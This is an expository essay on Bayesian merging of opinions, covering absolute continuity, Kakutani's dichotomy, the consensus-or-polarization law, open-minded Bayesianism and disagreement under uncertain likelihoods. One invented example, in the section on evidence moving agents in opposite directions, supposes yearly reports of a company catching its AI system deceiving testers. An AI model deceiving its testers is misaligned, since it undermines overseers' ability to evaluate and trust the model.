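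Weak merging therefore needs less than absolute continuity. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky give a necessary and sufficient condition for a slightly weaker property, almost weak merging. It requires forecasts of the near future to converge except in a set of periods whose share of the total shrinks to zero. They show that almost weak merging occurs in many cases where absolute continuity fails. One sufficient condition is that one agent's measure is "diffused around" the other's. This means roughly that it gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the other measure, however small, but not necessarily to that measure itself.

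The coin again shows why this is enough. Suppose one agent knows that the bias is 0.65, while the other starts with probability spread evenly over all biases. The second agent gives probability 0 to exactly 0.65 but positive probability to every interval around it. If 6,500 of the first 10,000 tosses land heads, the informed agent gave that sequence about 84 times the probability that the other did. That is a little over six doublings, or less than a thousandth of a doubling per toss. The ratio grows without limit, which is why the agents never merge in the strong sense, but it grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of tosses. If the second agent's forecasts kept differing from 65% by some fixed amount on a fixed share of the tosses, the ratio would grow exponentially. So the forecasts must come close to 65% on nearly all tosses.

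Agents can also come to agree about the near future because their differences concern a past that no longer matters. Lee, in *Merging of Forecasts in Markov Models*, studies agents who receive signals about a changing state of the world. In an ergodic Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, and the influence of the starting state fades. Lee finds that any forecasts merge in such a chain, so the agents can agree about how the state will evolve without ever agreeing on what it was in the distant past.

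## When one agent rules out what the other thinks possible

The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised never assigning a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except a logical falsehood or truth. He called this "Cromwell's rule", after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley recommended giving a little probability, even one in a million, to the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese, because someone who gives it none would not change their mind even if astronauts came back with samples of the cheese.

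### Zero and one in a million

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a million, then makes a series of observations that each favour it by a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability rises to about 0.1% after ten observations, 51% after twenty and 97% after twenty-five, while an agent who starts at 0 stays at 0 throughout.

These agents are hard to tell apart at first. If both round their opinions to the nearest percentage point, both report 0% for the first twelve observations, and one of them reports 1% at the thirteenth. A report of 0% is therefore weak evidence of dogmatism. It would be stronger evidence if an agent stayed at 0% after observations that they accept as strongly favouring the hypothesis.

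A tiny prior can have much the same effect as a dogmatic one for as long as people observe the agent. With the weak 51% to 49% signal described earlier, an agent who starts at one in a million needs about 17,000 observations to reach even odds. Someone who saw only the first thousand could not tell this agent from a dogmatic one, even though the two differ sharply under the convergence theorems.

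Nobody can follow Cromwell's rule completely when there are enough possibilities. An agent who is unsure of a coin's bias, for example, can give probability 1/10 or more to at most ten biases, 1/100 or more to at most a hundred, and so on. All the biases with positive probability therefore fit in a list, though it may be infinite. No list can contain every number between 0 and 1, so the agent must give probability 0 to almost every exact bias. Many philosophers recommend "regular" priors, which give positive probability to everything possible, but as Nielsen and Stewart point out, no such priors exist in large enough spaces.

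An agent can give an event probability 0 without thinking it impossible. An agent who is sure that a coin is fair gives probability 0 to every particular endless sequence of tosses, even though the agent knows that one of them will occur. Such zeros are unavoidable, but they prevent merging only when another agent gives positive probability to an event that the first agent gives probability 0.

### Disagreement about endless patterns

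Two agents can disagree in this way even if neither rules out anything observable in a finite time. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* compares an agent who is sure that a coin is fair with one who is sure that it lands on a particular side a third of the time. Both give a positive probability to every finite record, including a thousand heads in a row, which Zaffora Blando calls "local" absolute continuity. The agents are still mutually singular, like the earlier pair who were sure of 50% and 70%.

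These agents are openly certain about the bias, but a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1948 covers cases in which the disagreement is much harder to see. Two agents each regard the observations as independent, so neither learns anything about later observations from earlier ones, although their forecasts may vary from one observation to the next. They must also agree about which results are possible at each observation. Kakutani proved that the two agents' probability distributions over an infinite sequence of observations are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular.

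Which of the two holds depends on the Hellinger affinity between the agents' forecasts. Calculating it for one observation means multiplying the two agents' probabilities for each possible result, taking the square root of each product, and adding up the roots. The affinity is 1 if the two forecasts are identical and lower if they differ. The agents are mutually absolutely continuous if the product of the affinities over all observations is positive, and mutually singular if it is zero.

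This explains why the agents in the earlier example of noisy measurements merged only if the squares of their differences had a finite sum. The same condition applies to coin tosses, because when one forecast of a toss is 50% and the other differs from it by a small amount e, the affinity is about 1 − e²/2. Suppose one agent thinks every toss is fair, while another thinks toss number m has a probability of 1/2 + 0.3/m of landing heads. The product of the affinities is then about 0.92, so both agents expect to merge. They will merge without either learning anything, because the tosses they disagree about most come first.

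If the second agent's probabilities are 1/2 + 0.3/√m instead, the product is zero, so the agents are mutually singular. Yet neither seems dogmatic, since their forecasts of the ten-thousandth toss differ by only 0.3 percentage points and both are certain that the long-run proportion of heads will be one half. They contradict each other only about subtler patterns, such as a weighted average like the one in the earlier example.

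Even a million tosses would do little to expose this contradiction. The product of the affinities would still be about 0.52, so by a standard inequality the distance between the agents' initial forecasts of those tosses is at most about 0.86. The agents therefore could not initially have assigned probabilities of 95% and 5% to any event that those tosses would settle. Yet the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 at the start and remains 1 after every toss.

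The proof uses the likelihood ratio from the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. As QuantEcon explains, the expected square root of this ratio after n observations equals the product of the first n affinities. The expectation is taken using the beliefs of the agent whose probabilities are in the denominator. If the product goes to zero, this agent is certain that the ratio will shrink to zero, which happens only when the two measures are mutually singular. If the product stays positive, the ratio converges strongly enough that one agent's measure can be recovered from the other's and the limiting ratio, so absolute continuity holds.

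### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

Kakutani's theorem allows no intermediate case because his agents never learn from the data. Agents who do learn can partly satisfy absolute continuity, and Nielsen and Stewart worked out what they should expect in that case. Their result, the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, generalises the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

It starts from a theorem of Henri Lebesgue, which implies that any measure P can be written as a mixture

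P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ,

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Pˢ and Q are mutually singular, and δ is a number from 0 to 1. Nielsen and Stewart call δ the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. It is 1 when absolute continuity holds completely and 0 when P and Q are mutually singular.

The law requires that the evidence eventually settle every question on which the agents have an opinion, and that Q give positive probability to every finite body of evidence to which P does. Under these conditions, P gives probability δ to the agents' merging and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them going to 1, its maximum. P must therefore give probability 0 to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or never settling.

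To see why, imagine that under P the data come from Pᵃ with probability δ and from Pˢ otherwise. If they come from Pᵃ, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that both agents' forecasts merge with those of Pᵃ, and hence with each other, because Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to both P and Q. If the data come from Pˢ, the forecasts of P merge with those of Pˢ. But some event has probability 1 under Pˢ and 0 under Q, and no evidence can change either probability, so Q stays at a distance of 1 from Pˢ. The distance between P and Q therefore goes to 1.

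In the earlier example, where one agent spreads probability over all biases and the other considers only biases up to one half, δ is 1/2. But δ can also be less than 1 when both agents consider the same range of biases. Let Q spread probability evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. Let P give 10% to the coin being exactly fair and spread the other 90% evenly. The evenly spread part of P's opinion is identical to Q's, so it is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. The remaining part gives probability 1 to the proportion of heads approaching exactly one half, which has probability 0 for Q. So δ is 0.9, and P gives a 90% chance to merging and a 10% chance to maximal polarization.

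At every stage, the distance between the two agents equals P's current probability that the coin is exactly fair, because the rest of P's opinion matches Q's. If 50 of the first 100 tosses land heads, a fair coin had about an 8% chance of producing that number. Q spreads its probability evenly over the coin's possible biases, so it considered all 101 possible numbers of heads equally likely and gave this one a chance of about 1%. The likelihood ratio in favour of exact fairness is therefore about 8, which raises P's odds from 1:9 to about 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

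| Tosses | Distance if exactly 50% land heads | Distance if exactly 60% land heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | less than 0.00000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | practically 0 |

The agents keep making nearly the same forecast of the next toss even as the distance rises towards 1. Suppose that 5,050 of the first 10,000 tosses land heads, a typical result for a fair coin. P is then about 84% sure that the coin is exactly fair, while Q still gives that hypothesis probability 0. But P's probability of heads on the next toss is about 50.1%, and Q's is 50.5%. Scoring their forecasts of single tosses would therefore give almost no evidence about which agent was right.

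Such a disagreement matters only when someone cares whether a quantity has one exact value, as scientists sometimes do. If one researcher thinks a drug may have exactly no effect, and another spreads probability smoothly over all possible effects, they differ in the same way as P and Q.

P gives every event at least 90% of the probability that Q does, so Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Q is therefore certain that the two agents' opinions will merge, while P gives a 10% chance that they will end up as far apart as two agents' opinions can be.

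### When the truth is missing from the list

In the cases so far, at least one agent considered the truth possible. If none does, evidence can make them all confident of something false. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior of an agent who rules out the truth concentrates on the hypotheses closest to it. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the closest hypothesis is the one whose likelihood falls most slowly relative to the truth's as evidence accumulates.

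Suppose, for example, a coin lands heads 55% of the time, but an agent considers only two possible chances of heads, 1/3 and 2/3. Each head doubles the odds of 2/3 against 1/3 and each tail halves them, so the odds double 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 times per toss on average, and the agent becomes certain that the chance is 2/3. A second agent, who considers only 40% and 90%, becomes certain of 40% after watching the same tosses. The two disagree by about 27 percentage points about every future toss, even though neither gave probability 0 to any finite record and each became certain of the hypothesis on their list that best fit the tosses.

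Agents who share the same incomplete list of hypotheses agree more easily, but they are no better at finding the truth. In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, Bengt Autzen discusses an agent who is sure that a coin is biased towards either heads or tails, when it is fair. If the two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent gives them equal priors, the agent's log-odds in base 2 are the number of heads minus the number of tails. For a fair coin, this difference has no tendency to rise or fall, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses is about 48% after 100 tosses and about 94% after 10,000.

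Even then, the agent does not settle on either hypothesis. With probability 1, the numbers of heads and tails become equal again infinitely often, so the agent keeps returning to 50% and then growing nearly certain again, sometimes of the opposite hypothesis. The two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so no amount of data permanently favours either. A second agent with a different prior over the same two biases would usually be nearly certain of the same false hypothesis at the same time. An observer could easily mistake their agreement for a sign that the evidence had settled the question.

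### Adding hypotheses later

One remedy is to let agents add hypotheses as they think of them. Standard Bayesian updating does not allow this, because a hypothesis missing from the original list has probability 0, and updating cannot raise it. Philosophers have long suggested setting aside some probability at the start for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that the truth is something nobody has yet formulated. When someone proposes a new theory, the agent gives it part of the catch-all's probability as its prior. In 2016, Wenmackers and Romeijn developed this idea into several versions of what they call open-minded Bayesianism.

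Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, asked whether such agents still converge to the truth once somebody has proposed it. They do if the number of new hypotheses is finite, because after the last one arrives they are ordinary Bayesian agents with the truth on their list. But scientists aren't told when the true theory has been proposed, so they may keep adding hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that if false hypotheses keep arriving forever, all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism can fail to converge.

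In one version, which Wenmackers and Romeijn call "silent", the agent may give a new hypothesis any posterior and scales down the others to make room. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already considers this hypothesis. Now and then someone proposes a new theory on which the next toss is certain to land tails. If the agent gives each such theory 11% when it is proposed, the agent's probability for tails will jump to about 20% each time, however many of these theories have already failed.

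The "hybrid" version limits this freedom by making the agent take each new prior from a fixed reserve. This is not enough, because people who invent a hypothesis after seeing the data can make it fit perfectly. Suppose that a coin is fair, and that the agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 50% and keeps the other 50% in reserve. After twenty tosses, someone proposes a theory on which exactly those twenty results were certain and the next toss has an 80% chance of landing heads. The agent gives the theory a prior of only one in 2,048 from the reserve. But the probability of those twenty results was only about one in a million under the fair-coin hypothesis, so the agent now favors the new theory by 1,024 to 1 and forecasts heads with a probability of almost 80%.

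Further tosses will discredit this theory, but by then there are more results for another theory to fit. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the agent can halve the prior for each new hypothesis, so that the reserve never runs out, and still be misled infinitely often. Gaps between proposals that lengthen slightly each time are enough to cause this. Earman had worried that successive theories would get shares of the catch-all too small to stand a chance. In this setting, the danger is instead that false theories accumulate too much probability.

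The failure does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, even though the agent gave the truth a prior of 50% throughout, because the agent's successive opinions do not come from any single prior. There are about a million possible runs of twenty tosses, and for each of them someone could have proposed a theory that fitted it perfectly. An agent who had considered all these theories in advance could not have given each a prior of one in 2,048, because the total would have been over 500. This agent instead waits to see which run occurs and then gives that prior to the theory that matches it.

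Sterkenburg and de Heide's fix is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. The agent treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so its posterior when it is proposed equals its prior. In the example, the theory that fits all twenty tosses would start with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it instead of 1,024 to 1 in its favour. With this rule and a limited reserve, they proved that the agent's forecasts of the next observation almost surely converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis has been proposed. They left open whether forecasts of the whole future also converge.

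Two agents who follow this rule will therefore come to agree about the next observation if both eventually consider the truth. Whether they should follow it is disputed. Scientists often credit a new theory for explaining facts already known, and Wenmackers and Romeijn saw an advantage in allowing for this. The objection is that if a theory was designed to fit certain data, counting those data as evidence for it uses them twice. The rule also does not help if nobody ever proposes the truth.

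### Whether rationality requires absolute continuity

If rationality required agents' beliefs to be absolutely continuous with respect to each other, lasting disagreement on shared and complete evidence would show that at least one agent was irrational. The strongest argument against this idea comes from *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996), which proves the Blackwell–Dubins theorem by turning lasting disagreement into a series of bets.

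Suppose one agent always gives heads a probability of 60% and another always gives it 50%. They agree that the second will pay the first £9 if a toss lands heads, and the first will pay the second £11 if it lands tails. The first agent expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = £1 per toss, and the second expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = £1 per toss. If they repeat the bet forever, the law of large numbers implies that each is certain to gain an average of £1 per toss by their own probabilities, so each gives probability 0 to the outcome the other is certain of.

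Miller and Sanchirico showed how to do this for any two agents whose forecasts keep differing by at least some fixed amount. Whenever their forecasts differ by that much, the agents bet on the event, settling each bet before making the next. The events may change, but the stakes can always be set so that both agents expect to gain £1 from each bet. The stakes also stay within a fixed limit, so the law of large numbers applies. Agents whose forecasts keep differing therefore disagree about which long-run results are possible, so absolute continuity fails.

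The proof confirms the theorem but makes it look much less impressive. Miller and Sanchirico argue that nobody has explained what absolute continuity means for people's behaviour, except that their forecasts will converge. If they are right, assuming absolute continuity is close to assuming the conclusion. They add that nothing in Bayes' rule makes absolute continuity likely. An agent's prior is equivalent to a list of forecasts of the next observation, one for every possible history. If someone filled in two such lists at random, the entries would have no reason to become more alike as the histories got longer.

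They also explain why absolute continuity seems like a mild assumption. With a finite number of outcomes, an agent who gives them all equal probability has ruled nothing out, so every other agent's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to that agent's. With endless coin tosses, giving equal probability to all sequences of the same length amounts to being certain that the coin is fair, which is a very strong opinion. Kalai and Lehrer had defended absolute continuity with the idea of a "grain of truth", meaning that an agent's prior gives some positive weight to the true process as a whole. Miller and Sanchirico reply that an agent can give positive weight only to a countable list of processes, and must know a great deal before the first observation to know which list contains the true one.

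Nielsen and Stewart also ask which prior would be the standard if rationality required an agent's prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to some other prior. No single prior could be the standard for everyone. For each exact bias of a coin, some agent might be certain of it, so the standard would have to give positive probability to every possible bias, and no prior can do that. Requiring agents to match their probabilities to known objective chances does not help, because those chances usually fix only a small part of anyone's opinions.

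They also point out that slightly weakening the assumptions is enough to lose the guarantee of consensus. Their law still requires Q to allow for any finite evidence that P allows for, and drops absolute continuity only for events that no finite evidence could settle, yet polarization becomes possible. They conclude that the guarantee comes largely from a strong assumption for which nobody has given a good reason. A Bayesian must therefore either stop claiming that sound methods always resolve disagreements through shared evidence, or find grounds for restricting priors much more than the rules of probability do.

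Earman suggested one way to keep the assumption of absolute continuity without requiring it of everyone. In a passage that Nielsen and Stewart quote, he wrote that "decisions on zero priors help to define scientific communities". On this view, people who rule out different things belong to different communities, and the theorem applies only within each. Nielsen and Stewart object that if communities are defined this way, it is no longer an open question whether their members satisfy absolute continuity. The objection is fair if the suggestion is meant to show that real scientists satisfy the assumption. The suggestion is harmless as a definition, but it provides no guarantee of agreement in disputes between communities, where one would be most useful.

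To answer the complaint that absolute continuity has no independent meaning, Zaffora Blando connects it with algorithmic randomness, a branch of the theory of computation. The agents have priors that a computer could calculate. On one definition, a stream of data is random for such an agent if no computable betting strategy would make unlimited money on it at odds the agent considers fair. If an agent is sure that a coin is fair, a stream with 60% heads in the long run is not random for that agent, because someone could make unlimited money by repeatedly betting on heads. In effect, the random streams are those with all the statistical regularities that the agent expects and a computer could test for.

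Zaffora Blando shows that if every stream that is random for one agent is also random for another, the first agent's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, so the first expects to merge with the second. This holds for most of the standard definitions of randomness. The exception is weak 1-randomness, which is so permissive that the proportion of heads in a random sequence of fair coin tosses need not approach one half. Agents who agree about which streams are random in this sense may still fail to merge. Under each of the definitions, if no stream is random for both agents, their priors are mutually singular.

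The result gives absolute continuity a clearer meaning, as agreement about which large-scale regularities the data will show. It does not make the condition easier to satisfy, because every definition of randomness that guarantees merging requires at least as much agreement as absolute continuity does. It also does not explain why rational people should expect the same regularities. The agent who gives 10% to an exactly fair coin counts some streams that settle at one half as random, and the agent who spreads probability evenly counts none of them as random, but the mathematics does not show that either agent is unreasonable.

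Sometimes people do have good reason to expect the same regularities. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when everyone agrees that the observations are independent and come from the same distribution, with only a few unknown numbers, such as a coin's bias. The two agents who expected mostly heads and mostly tails were in this position, since they disagreed strongly about the coin's bias but agreed on what kind of process they were watching.

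## When the same evidence is read differently

Two agents can give probability zero to the same events, see the same evidence and still end up further apart, because they disagree about what the evidence supports. Savage excluded this by assuming shared likelihoods. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not exclude it, since it covers only forecasts of the data and questions the data would settle. The disagreement can appear after one observation and persist after infinitely many.

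### Evidence that moves two agents in opposite directions

In the first example, the concerned and sceptical agents moved 87 points apart even though both of their probabilities rose. Nielsen and Stewart's stricter definition of polarization about a particular claim requires the lower probability to fall and the higher one to rise. If neither agent starts at 0 or 1, this happens exactly when the evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 for the agent with the lower probability and above 1 for the other.

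Their main example continues the election forecast described earlier, in which one polling expert gave four candidates probabilities of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4, and another gave them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to another. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Both then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries, which eliminates the other two. The first party's chance falls to 1/3 for the first expert, who had thought candidate 3 twice as likely to win as candidate 1, and rises to 2/3 for the second, who had thought candidate 1 twice as likely to win as candidate 3.

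For the first expert, the news had a probability of 2/5 if the first party wins and 4/7 if it loses, a likelihood ratio of 0.7. For the second, the probabilities were 6/7 and 3/5, a ratio of about 1.43. Neither has made a mistake. The first expert thinks the party has nominated its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has nominated the strongest candidate in the race.

The experts agree on how likely the news was given each eventual winner. It was certain if candidate 1 or 3 wins and impossible otherwise. They disagree on how likely it was given "the first party wins" because that claim covers two candidates, and they give those candidates different probabilities. The likelihood of evidence under a broad claim is the average of its likelihoods under the specific ways the claim could be true, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. "AI will cause a catastrophe" is a broad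 claim, so two people could agree on how likely a piece of news is under every detailed scenario and still disagree about what it implies.

Evidence can also separate agents who start in complete agreement about a claim. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, one agent gives a statement G a probability of 10% and the other gives it 90%. Both think that a coin is fair and that its toss has nothing to do with G. Both therefore give 50% to the claim that G and "the coin lands heads" are either both true or both false. If the coin lands heads, this claim is true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%. If it lands tails, they become 90% and 10%. Both agents can work out before the toss that the result will put them 80 points apart.

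In 1979, Lord and colleagues showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. Ross and Anderson wrote in 1982 that no imaginable normative strategy for using evidence would produce this behaviour. Nielsen and Stewart's examples refute that general claim, and in 2014 Jern and colleagues gave Bayesian explanations of some polarization experiments. Polarization alone therefore doesn't show whether the participants were rational. That depends on whether each side had good reason for its likelihoods.

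An invented example shows how quickly opposite readings of the same evidence could separate the two AI camps. Suppose that each year a company may report that it caught one of its AI systems deceiving its testers. The concerned agent thinks such a report is twice as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not, because she takes it as a sign that AI systems are becoming deceptive. The sceptical agent thinks it is half as probable, because he takes it as a sign that testing works. After reports in five successive years, the concerned agent has gone from 20% to about 89%, and the sceptical agent from 0.12% to about 0.004%. The ratio of their odds would have stayed at 208 if they had shared likelihoods, but it quadruples with each report and reaches about 213,000.

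Meanwhile, their forecasts of the reports converge. Suppose the concerned agent thinks a report in any year has a probability of 2/3 if a catastrophe is coming and 1/3 if not, and the sceptical agent reverses these figures. At the start, the concerned agent gives a 40% probability to a report in the coming year, and the sceptical agent gives 67%. After five reports, their probabilities for the next one are 63% and 67%. Checking these forecasts would do almost nothing to show either agent that they had misread the reports.

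### When agents are unsure what the evidence means

Both agents in that example are sure of their own readings. More careful agents would allow that they might have misread the evidence, and this might bring them back into agreement. Much earlier formal work on evidence could not address this possibility because it attached a single likelihood function to each hypothesis, as Halpern and Pucella (2005) point out in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*. Acemoglu and colleagues studied agents who are uncertain about the likelihoods as well as the hypothesis.

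In their binary model, a claim is either true or false, and two agents watch the same endless series of signals, each either "up" or "down". The signals behave like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, so the proportion of "up" signals approaches some long-run share. But neither agent is sure what that share would be if the claim were true, or if it were false.

*Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, gives a simple case. Both agents believe that the long-run share will be either 70% or 30%, and that either figure is possible whether the claim is true or false. Suppose they give 70% a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the share turns out to be 70%, either the claim is true and the signal works as expected, or the claim is false and the signal misleads. A 70% share is nine times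 as probable if the claim is true, so the whole endless series has a likelihood ratio of 9 and multiplies each agent's prior odds for the claim by 9.

The first few signals count for nearly as much as they would if the agents were sure the signals were reliable. One "up" signal multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.94, compared with 2.33 without that doubt. But once "up" signals outnumber "down" signals by ten, the odds have been multiplied by 8.98 in total, and no number of further signals can raise that multiplier above 9. An agent who started at 20% would level off at 69%, and one who started at 0.12% would level off at 1.1%.

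The two would also disagree about whether the signal is misleading. The agent who ends at 1.1% is 98.9% sure that it is, while the agent who ends at 69% puts the probability at 31%. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same pattern in real disputes. An economist who believes that subsidies do not raise investment tends to doubt the methods of a study that finds they do, and people who were convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction tended to regard contrary reports from inspectors as biased. In the model, this can happen without anyone reasoning badly, because an agent who follows Bayes' rule will doubt a source whose message they find improbable enough.

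The general formula has the same form. Let ρ be the long-run share of "up" signals that the agents observe. Let f₁(ρ) be the probability density that an agent gave to this share beforehand on the supposition that the claim is true, and f₀(ρ) the density on the supposition that it is false. In the limit,

posterior odds of the claim = prior odds × f₁(ρ) / f₀(ρ).

Acemoglu and colleagues call the inverse of this fraction the asymptotic likelihood ratio. The order of the signals doesn't matter, so the agents learn only one number, ρ, from an endless series, and they update on it as they would on any single observation. If an agent gives every possible value of ρ a positive, finite density in both cases, the fraction is never zero or infinite, and the agent never becomes certain of the claim. Two agents with different priors will then disagree forever, except by coincidence.

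Shared evidence can also permanently widen the gap between two agents. Suppose their asymptotic likelihood ratios differ by at least some fixed amount at every share. If both start at 50%, their beliefs will differ in the limit, whatever they observe. The gap also grows if their priors differ slightly, so Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that such agents can be certain in advance that shared evidence will increase their disagreement.

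These problems do not arise when agents are unsure only about how strong a signal is. Lasting disagreement requires some doubt about which way the evidence points. The 2006 version includes a proof that two agents will learn the truth and agree if both are certain that most signals will read "up" when the claim is true and "down" when it is false, even if they have no idea whether "most" means 51% or 99%.

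Such doubt can be reasonable, because more "up" signals do not always support the claim. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a country suspected of having a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is evidence of a programme, and residue at three sites looks close to proof. But if inspectors find residue everywhere in the country, the best explanation is that their instruments are responding to something else.

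### Why each agent expects to be the only one who learns

Agents who share the same small doubts about a signal can end up close to agreement. In the example with 70% and 30%, if the agents were 99.9% sure of the signal instead of 90% sure, the endless series would have a likelihood ratio of 999, and agents who began at 1/3 and 2/3 would finish within a fifth of a percentage point of each other. Acemoglu and colleagues' central example shows that this result depends on the agents having the same doubts.

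Two agents, Ann and Ben, have priors of 1/3 and 2/3 for the claim. Ann expects 70% of signals to be "up" if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Ben expects 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that, in either case, the actual share will be within half a percentage point of the figure they expect. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the signals being uninformative, meaning that any share from 0 to 100% is equally probable whether the claim is true or false.

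If the share is 70%, Ann gave it a density of about 99 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The ratio is about 9,900, so Ann becomes almost certain of the claim. For Ben, 70% is outside both expected ranges, so its density is 0.01 either way. His ratio is 1, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and goes back to 2/3.

| Long-run share of "up" | Ann | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
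|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 33% | almost 0% | 33 |
| 30% | almost 0% | 67% | 67 |
| 70% | almost 100% | 67% | 33 |
| 72% | 33% | almost 100% | 67 |
| outside both agents' ranges | 33% | 67% | 33 |

As the agents' doubts shrink towards zero, the gap is never less than 1/3, whatever the signals are. Ann is 99% sure that the share will fall in one of her own ranges, so she expects to learn whether the claim is true. She also knows what Ben expects, so she can work out that a share in those ranges will leave him with his prior. Ben reasons the same way about her, so each is nearly certain of being the only one to learn the truth.

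They can also calculate how far apart they should expect to end up. Ann gives the claim a probability of 1/3, and she expects a gap of 1/3 if it is true and 2/3 if it is false. Her expected gap is therefore (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9, or about 56 percentage points, compared with 33 before they saw the evidence. Ben gets the same result. If both had started at 50%, each would expect them to end up 50 points apart.

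In a more extreme variant from the 2006 version, an agent who sees a high share of "up" signals, but not the share they expected, thinks the signals are more likely to be reversed than merely stronger or weaker than expected. If the share were 70%, Ann would become nearly certain that the claim is true, and Ben would become nearly certain that it is false.

Such expectations affect what people do. Suppose Ann owns a ticket that pays £100 if the claim is true, which she values at £33, and Ben can make her a take-it-or-leave-it offer either now or after the signals. Buying now gives Ben an expected profit of about £33. He waits, because waiting gives him an expected profit of about £44: he thinks there is a 2/3 probability that he will become nearly certain of the claim while Ann is still willing to sell for £33. If both knew how to read the signals, they would value the ticket equally afterwards,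 so Ben would gain nothing by waiting and would buy at once.

This is consistent with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Ann and Ben each give every possible share of "up" signals a positive density whether the claim is true or false, so their probabilities are mutually absolutely continuous, even over the claim and the signals together. Their forecasts of the signals therefore merge, as the theorem requires. After a long enough series with 70% "up", both give the next signal a 70% chance of reading "up", and they disagree only about the claim, which the signals do not settle. In the earlier example of the two mints, each agent gave probability zero to the other's reading of the tosses, but Ann and Ben can keep disagreeing even though neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible.

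### How the size and shape of the doubts matter

Acemoglu and colleagues' first main result generalises this example. If two agents are certain how to read the signals and will therefore learn the truth, some arbitrarily small doubts about that reading will always make both nearly certain of a lasting gap above a fixed size. Each still expects to learn the truth, so a person's confidence that the evidence will be decisive for them is a poor guide to whether it will produce agreement. The result holds even if the agents' expected shares get closer as their doubts shrink. However, not every small doubt has this effect. If Ann and Ben expected the same share and had the same doubts, both would learn the truth and the gap would nearly disappear.

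Their example is also artificial in that Ben treats 70% as no closer to 72% than to 28%. Most people would regard a near miss as roughly what they had expected. Acemoglu and colleagues proved a weaker version of the result in which more "up" signals never count against the claim. In that version, the agents give a lasting gap some positive probability instead of being almost certain of it.

The second main result applies to agents who do think small errors are more plausible than large ones, and it depends on how fast plausibility falls as the error grows. Suppose Ann expects a share of 70% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, while Ben expects 80% and 20%. If the share turns out to be 70%, Ben must conclude either that the claim is true and his estimate was 10 points too high, or that it is false and his estimate was 50 points too low.

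If Ben's possible errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, these are errors of 2 and 10 standard deviations. The smaller error is about 700 billion billion times as plausible as the larger one, so Ben agrees with Ann that the claim is true. This ratio grows as his doubts shrink. Small doubts therefore don't prevent agreement when the distribution of errors has thin tails, as a normal distribution does.

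Now suppose that the plausibility of a large error is inversely proportional to the square of its size. An error of 50 points is then 1/25 as plausible as one of 10 points. This ratio stays the same however small Ben's doubts become, because shrinking them makes both errors less plausible in the same proportion. If he started at 50%, he stops at 96%, 4 points short of Ann. If he started at 0.12%, he stops at about 3%, while Ann is almost certain. Distributions like this have thick tails, and under them agents who expect different shares keep disagreeing.

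Thick tails are often the more realistic assumption. They arise when someone thinks their errors follow a normal distribution but doesn't know its standard deviation, which describes most people interpreting an unfamiliar kind of evidence. But in this model, thick tails produce a large lasting gap only if the agents expected very different evidence or if one of them started with a very low or very high prior. The gap shrinks to zero as their expected shares come together.

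The third result is that even agents who will finally disagree can agree closely for a long time first. The table shows what happens to Ann and Ben, with their original expectations of 70% and 72%, if exactly 70% of the signals read "up":

| Signals | Ann | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 30 | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 99.96% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 92% | 8 |
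| 20,000 | 99.98% | 67% | 33 |

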